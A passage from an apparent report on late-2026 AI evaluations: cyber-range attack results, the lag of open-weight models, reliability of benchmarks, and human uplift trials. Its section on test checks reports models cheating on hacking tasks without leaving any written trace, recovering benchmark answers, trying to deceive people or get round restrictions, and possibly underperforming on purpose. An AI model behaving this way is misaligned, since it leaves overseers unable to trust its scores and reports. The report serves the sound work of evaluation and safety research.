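GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the best available indication of that difference, since the model had led on The Last Ones in July. AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Counting only complete attacks can also make gradual progress look sudden, because a model that completes most of an attack scores the same as one that completes none of it. Even so, GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and solved the range every time it finished a run.

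The perfect scores show that GPT-6.2 Astra performs consistently on one network, but not what share of well-built networks it could break into. Agents' results on any one task tend to be very consistent, so 12 runs on 12 different networks would have been much stronger evidence of general ability than 12 runs on the same one.

AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked, which it describes as "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. A model could succeed on The Last Ones by finding what the designers had left for it, but on Zero Energy it had to find something that the designers and their expert reviewers had missed.

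OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second condition. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical.

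### The limits of the Zero Energy test

AISI made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The test is therefore evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can get from a foothold to its goal, but not that it can break into such a company from outside. The result can still be compared with The Last Ones, where agents also start with some access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake does not explain why it failed.

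A foothold is a realistic starting point for some attackers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on a target. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

A more serious limit is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders or trying to stop them. The result still shows that the models can find a way through a carefully built network and complete an attack without human help. It does not show whether they could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

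Separate tests suggest that detection would be a real obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy, the range that Sol failed and Astra was the first to solve, left this skill largely untested.

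*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested what a defender can do more directly, by setting AI attackers against AI defenders on several simulated networks. Without a defender, the attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100%. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took none of the 15 machines in 48 minutes. The same defender was less effective on a company network, where it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines taken by 45%. Both sides used models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the study doesn't show who would win today.

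Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra was unable to attack "fully hardened targets" successfully. This seems to conflict with AISI's support for the Critical rating, which depends on treating Zero Energy as a hardened target. The two evaluators may mean different levels of protection by "hardened". Until they test the same model against the same defences, it is safer to say that GPT-6 Astra can defeat good security practice on a small, unmonitored network than that it can defeat hardened systems in general.

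Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. Thesis9 points out that the small size gave the models fewer possible routes to find but also less to search through. It is therefore unclear how the result would apply to a large company, or whether a larger network would be safer.

A little evidence comes from a real cloud system, AISI's own research platform, where AISI had several frontier models look for configuration errors. One model found a five-step chain that could have given an ordinary user access to other users' work and data. The tokens cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. The exercise supports the finding that models can link weaknesses together, but it doesn't show whether they could do so undetected, because they had permission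 to look and didn't need to hide their activity.

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off. It had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model a few days later with tighter safeguards. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users and monitors how they use it. The results therefore apply to the underlying model, not to the version ordinary customers get. They would also apply to a copy run from stolen parameters.

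### How far open-weight models trail

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. In mid-2026, AISI measured this delay for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It ran each one on the same tests as the closed models, found the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
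|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. This summary covers the best open-weight model on each kind of test and leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones. V4-Pro did worse on that test than a model released seven months earlier, which was itself behind the frontier.

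The result for short tasks is fairly robust. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and the pairings stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. We can't tell from the step count whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. If it lost track, better scaffolding might help, and AISI says that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because of its set-up.

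Open-weight models were also cheaper. An attempt of 100 million tokens on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The lower price matters more on tasks the model can already do than on ones where it keeps stalling at the same point. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

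AISI warns against using the lag of four to seven months to forecast when open-weight models will match newer closed ones. Such a forecast would give August to November 2026 for Mythos Preview and January to April 2027 for GPT-6 Astra. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before the jump in ability that AISI saw in April 2026, so the lag cannot be used to estimate how long open-weight developers will need to reproduce that jump. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

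A model's lag behind the leader in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows, if progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 70% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, the same lag means tasks only half as long.

Not every defender gets the full four to seven months. AISI counts from a closed model's release, but only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview in April. The public first got access to a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Companies without early access therefore had about two months less to prepare with comparable tools.

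## Checks on the tests themselves

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Cheating and lenient marking inflate scores, while tight token budgets and the use of early model versions lower them. A test that has become too easy also can't show how strong the best models are. Several studies from 2026 measured these errors and found some large enough to change a result completely.

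### Cheating in hacking tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, analyses five models' behaviour on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counts it as cheating when an agent reaches its goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although AISI prompted none of them to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

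| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 is based on 67 of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, each rate is uncertain by at least two or three percentage points. In that case, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

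To review so many runs, AISI had a language model read the full record of each one and mark any cheating. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that staff had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some attempts, so the cheating rates are lower bounds.

The rates also include failed attempts, so they don't show how far cheating would raise a score. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the results AISI has reported. If they are right, cheating has not inflated the published hacking scores, though reviewers can only report cheating they recognise.

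AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. Evaluators therefore can't just lower newer models' scores by a standard amount and have to check each model for cheating.

Asking a model about its behaviour is not a reliable check for cheating. When AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40%.

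### How cheating changes a time horizon

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that, on tasks that take people over eight hours, the agent cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's rates, which are shares of all runs, but it is more useful for estimating how cheating affects scores. If an automatic check passed an agent on half of its long runs and 16% of those passes were cheats, the agent's honest success rate would be 42%.

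METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, so its published time horizons should already exclude most of it. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and the result depended on how it counted the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
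|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress.

Counting cheats as successes makes the model look too strong, while counting them as failures may make it look too weak, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

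Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. METR thinks a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate.

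The number of cheating attempts found also depends on how thoroughly evaluators look. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that staff first inspected only runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and found many more attempts. The first check had missed many of these because they had failed and so had not produced high scores.

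### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models do so well on it that their scores no longer show which is better. On most benchmarks, the scores then bunch near the top. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher by answering correctly.

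A time horizon has no maximum score, so when a model saturates the test, its estimated time horizon has a wide uncertainty interval. Only failures on long tasks can rule out a very high value, and a model that solves most of the longest tasks has few such failures.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from roughly five to 66 hours. METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours, and the March correction lowered it to about 12. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to about eight or 20 hours.

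In its note on modelling assumptions, METR tried other defensible ways of analysing the same results.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Limit the length of every task to 8 hours | about 10–11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use other plausible curves | as low as about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

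All of these changes lower the estimate, so METR's standard method may overestimate the strongest models' horizons at 50% reliability. At 80%, it may underestimate them, since some of the other curves doubled the horizon. All the values in the table are well inside the published interval, and METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis.

The result for short tasks is surprising because an agent that made no mistakes on easy tasks would be better but would get a shorter 50% horizon. Occasional mistakes on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually, which moves its midpoint towards longer tasks.

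Opus 4.6's result drops when the public tasks are excluded. METR suspects that a few of those tasks happened to suit the model, which is strong at optimisation problems. The drop could also mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise for a while. METR (2026) reported that when it more than doubled the number of long tasks in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the early version of Mythos Preview was already too strong for the larger set to measure precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

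In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

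When a test fails to set an upper bound on a model's ability, readers who mistake the hardest task it solved for its limit will underestimate the model. Outside evaluators also become more dependent on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

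In the next evaluation, METR (2026) similarly judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one AI research task and information from Anthropic. These judgements may well be sound, but they are less independent than a measured time horizon.

### How settings change a score

AISI's results on The Last Ones showed that a tight token budget makes a model look weaker and progress look slower. A poor scaffold also lowers scores, although the choice between good ones may matter less. A commenter on the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says METR tried Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding scaffolds, and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. This evidence is second-hand and covers one set of tasks. How a scaffold manages the agent's growing record could matter much more on other work,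 such as a network attack lasting many hours.

Evaluators also have to choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Before a release, they often have access only to an early one. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model, and based them on an early checkpoint. A model can improve after such a checkpoint, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's ranges, so pre-release results are more likely to understate the final model's capabilities than to overstate them.

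Switching safeguards on or off changes what a test measures. A score with safeguards on understates the model's skill, because refusals count as failures, while a score with them off overstates what an ordinary customer can do. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI disables some safety filters to learn what models could do if someone misused them for cyberattacks.

To judge the safeguards, evaluators need scores on the same tasks with safeguards on and off. If an agent solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks with safeguards off and 10 with them on, the safeguards stop most of what the model could do for someone who simply asks. The test would not show how well they work against someone who rewords requests or splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

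### What automatic marking misses

SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's fix to an open-source program by running tests. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept the change. To compare the two standards, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

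Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Models' scores were on average 24 percentage points higher under automatic marking than under the maintainers' review, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches had only style problems, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original fault.

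To check whether automatic marking also rejected valid repairs, METR included 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 reported faults, and the maintainers found a valid repair for only one of them. The marking errors on this benchmark overwhelmingly make models look stronger than they are.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting could solve many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents.

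The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for late-2026 models. METR found weak evidence that the gap between the two standards was growing, but that evidence largely disappeared when METR included only models that led the field at release.

A more recent check suggests that a gap remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of combined benchmark results. Epoch's work differs from repairing open-source software, so the result does not update METR's figure of one half.

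Faulty tasks can make scores too high or too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed twice. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

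Some tests reject working code because it does not match details that were missing from the instructions, which makes models look weaker. Others check too little and pass unfinished work, which makes models look stronger. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Small differences between models at that level are weak evidence of which is better at programming. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

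### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might find the published answers and score too high. It might also do badly on purpose to seem less dangerous, or follow rules it would break in ordinary use.

Anthropic found a small number of cases of the first kind in March 2026. MIRI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. It tried to recover the answers in 18 runs and succeeded in two. Two extra correct answers would barely change the score on a large benchmark, but these cases show that a model can identify a test without being told.

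METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to deceive people or get round restrictions during internal use. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't distinguish such a model from one that really behaves better, and that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

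Evaluators have checked for deliberate underperformance partly by examining models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. This check is less reassuring for newer models, because AISI found that they often cheat without leaving any written trace of a decision to break the rules. Deliberate failure may be even harder to detect than cheating, which usually leaves evidence in the record of an agent's commands. A model that fails on purpose can leave the same record as one that made an honest mistake.

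## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Even an accurate test score doesn't show how much a model helps its users. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it, or with a newer system than with an older one. Experiments with programmers suggest uplift has grown since early 2025. There are few experiments on hacking and robotics, and the main ones tested models from 2025.

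### What random assignment adds

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, as they may be more skilled or have work that suits AI better. If they finish sooner, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the AI. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough participants or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in results is the effect of the AI.

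Two biology trials show that how much a model helps novices can differ greatly from how well it scores on its own. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory, in which 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the whole workflow, despite the models' strong benchmark scores.

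### Software developers

Early software trials had conflicting results on whether AI helped. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task. They estimated that AI features cut the time engineers spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In this METR trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

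The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. This is the best reason to be wary of self-reported time savings, including those from staff at AI companies.

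The two trials differed in their tools, tasks and participants. Someone who has worked on a program for years has less to gain from an assistant with no prior information about it, which may explain part of the gap between the results.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

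| Trial and participants | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

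Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only about 8%.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse because developers had less reason to accept working without AI.

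Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up mainly on the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, since they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

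METR's progress report says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but the February update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A speedup is believable because the known selection effects make the measured speedup too small, but the 18% and 4% figures are poor estimates of how much these developers gained.

METR considered several changes to its experiment. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from picking tasks, but it would put off even more of the keenest AI users and require more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same task.

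### Comparing two generations of model

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model). Each participant was assigned at random to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months after Opus 4.6.

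People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everybody had a capable model, so nobody had to work without AI, a requirement that had driven developers away from the earlier trial. Counting only active human time should also help account for people doing other work while an agent runs.

This design measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The figure of 1.8 compares the time taken to reach one level of performance, and it could be different at another level. It doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 had a script 1.8 times as fast after eight hours.

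The choice of task probably favoured the newer model, because models have improved fastest on verifiable tasks like this one. METR published the result as a research note, which goes through less review than its full research posts. The note is best read as showing that the method works and giving a first estimate.

### Models against experts in research

As well as optimising scripts, AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 20 models and 24 human experts made these judgements on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

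To separate judgement from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, run everyone's experiments. The expert or the model under test described an experiment, read the agent's report and designed the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given score with the time the best expert attempt needed on the same task. A model that reaches the score in 10 hours when the expert needed 20 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. But the standard was high, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average over six attempts with the best of two or more experts.

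Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

The tasks came with a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. It also exaggerates the model's disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score.

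None of the 540 classified model submissions in TasteVal contained a truly new component. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods. TasteVal is therefore a fair test of competent everyday research, but it provides little evidence about whether models or experts would be more likely to come up with a new idea.

TasteVal compares models with people, so it doesn't measure uplift. An uplift trial would let some experts consult Opus 5.5 about their experiments and compare their results with those of experts who couldn't. The gain might be large if the experts followed good advice, or small if they ignored it, as many of the novices in the biology study seem to have done. An expert and a model might also do better together than either would alone. For instance, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then disregarded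 any improvement smaller than that, which Fable 5.1 rarely did.

Because the model costs a thirtieth as much, though, a laboratory might use it without an expert. The comparison between the model and the expert is then more useful, because it helps the laboratory judge whether the model can do all of the work.

### Novices and professionals in hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial in hacking. AISI commissioned the study from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, about half of them with AI. Some were novices and others had technical skills, but none were expert attackers. The models included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1.

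The main test was whether participants could complete any of three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

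These figures do not rule out a substantial effect. If half of the participants were novices, the 18-point gain could be uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so the trial was too small to show whether AI helps novices a lot or not at all. It showed even less about the two harder chains, because almost nobody completed them with or without AI, a result that would be likely whether the model was slightly useful or useless.

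Novices gained most on the opening questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them with every step. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers using an open-weight model without refusal training would not have faced these refusals.

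RAND published a follow-up in June 2026, four weeks after the trial. Its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when processes stalled. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and used their models as chatbots, so they had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves.

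The follow-up had no group of novices, so it doesn't directly measure uplift. But where people almost always fail alone and an agent almost always succeeds, the uplift for anyone who can start the agent must be close to the agent's success rate. RAND concludes that these challenges are now within reach of anyone able to install Claude Code. A trial with novices would show how many can install it and recognise when the agent has gone wrong.

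A much larger comparison suggests, by contrast, that elite teams benefit most from AI. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams had AI agents and 958 did not. According to MSP Channel's *AI vs. human*, the teams with AI produced 1.4 times as much overall and up to 4.1 times as much among elite teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams.

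Teams entered the contest as AI teams or human-only teams, so the results mix the effect of AI with differences between the people who signed up. A strong team that has already built its own agent set-up is likely to do well because of both its skill and its use of AI. The contest is reasonable evidence that skilled people can use agents well. It is much weaker evidence that AI holds beginners back, and the small differences RAND found are too uncertain to show that beginners gain most.

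There is even less research on defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people with little experience of network data got better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* followed 45 professional analysts, who asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting technical data. The study helps show what analysts want from a model, but it does not report how much time they saved. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) similarly recorded how 41 contestants worked with AI over 24 hours.

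No public trial appears to have randomly assigned professional attackers, or defenders facing a live intruder, to work with or without an agent as strong as those of late 2026. We therefore do not know how much such agents help experts, or whether attackers or defenders gain more. The second question matters more for policy, because a tool that doubles the speed of both sides may leave the risk roughly where it was.

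### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams of four and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

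Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude dismissed the easiest method after believing incorrect information online, until the organisers gave them a hint. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been larger. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but the program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

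With only two teams, random assignment can't do much to make them alike. If two of the eight people were unusually good with hardware, they had a 43% chance of being put on the same team. All eight also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic expects that people less used to AI would show a smaller difference.

Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave most of the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

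| | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Ilie and colleagues included no new human teams, so their study also compares a model with people and doesn't measure uplift. Novices working with Opus 4.7 today might let it run and finish in about ten minutes, or they might slow it down by stepping in.

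The speed-up came on work that was mostly writing software. Opus 4.7 could steer the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. In 2025, people using a hand controller did this by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience has since written a program that fetches the ball autonomously, so the robot is capable of the task. Project Fetch is good evidence that models make robots easier for non-experts to program, but poor evidence about fine physical control.

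### Small samples and fixed tasks

The main weakness of these experiments is the small number of tasks, which adding participants would not fix. In TasteVal, a model's multiplier often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that these differences accounted for most of the uncertainty. Running the same eight tasks a hundred times would barely have narrowed the interval. METR's pilot had a single task, so it could not have shown whether the 1.8-fold speed-up holds for other research, even with thousands of participants.

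A speed-up on one task also doesn't speed up a whole job by the same amount. Suppose that optimising code takes a third of a researcher's week and a newer model makes this part 1.8 times as fast, while meetings, reading and waiting for results take as long as before. The researcher would save about 15% of the week.

Experiments with fixed tasks also can't show how AI changes what people choose to work on, which may be its largest effect. Some developers METR studied said they took on different kinds of task once they had agents. A person might use AI to build ten small tools that would never have been worth building by hand. By one measure that person is working much faster, but the tools may be worth little. METR (2026) therefore asked survey respondents separately about the speed of their work and the value of what they produced, though it warns that respondents struggle to answer such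 questions accurately.

One-day trials also miss effects that take longer to appear. Members of both Project Fetch teams guessed that the people without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software. If they were right, those people might also be quicker to repair the program a month later if a sensor failed or the manufacturer changed something. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people and their code for months.

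## Coding agents in real software work

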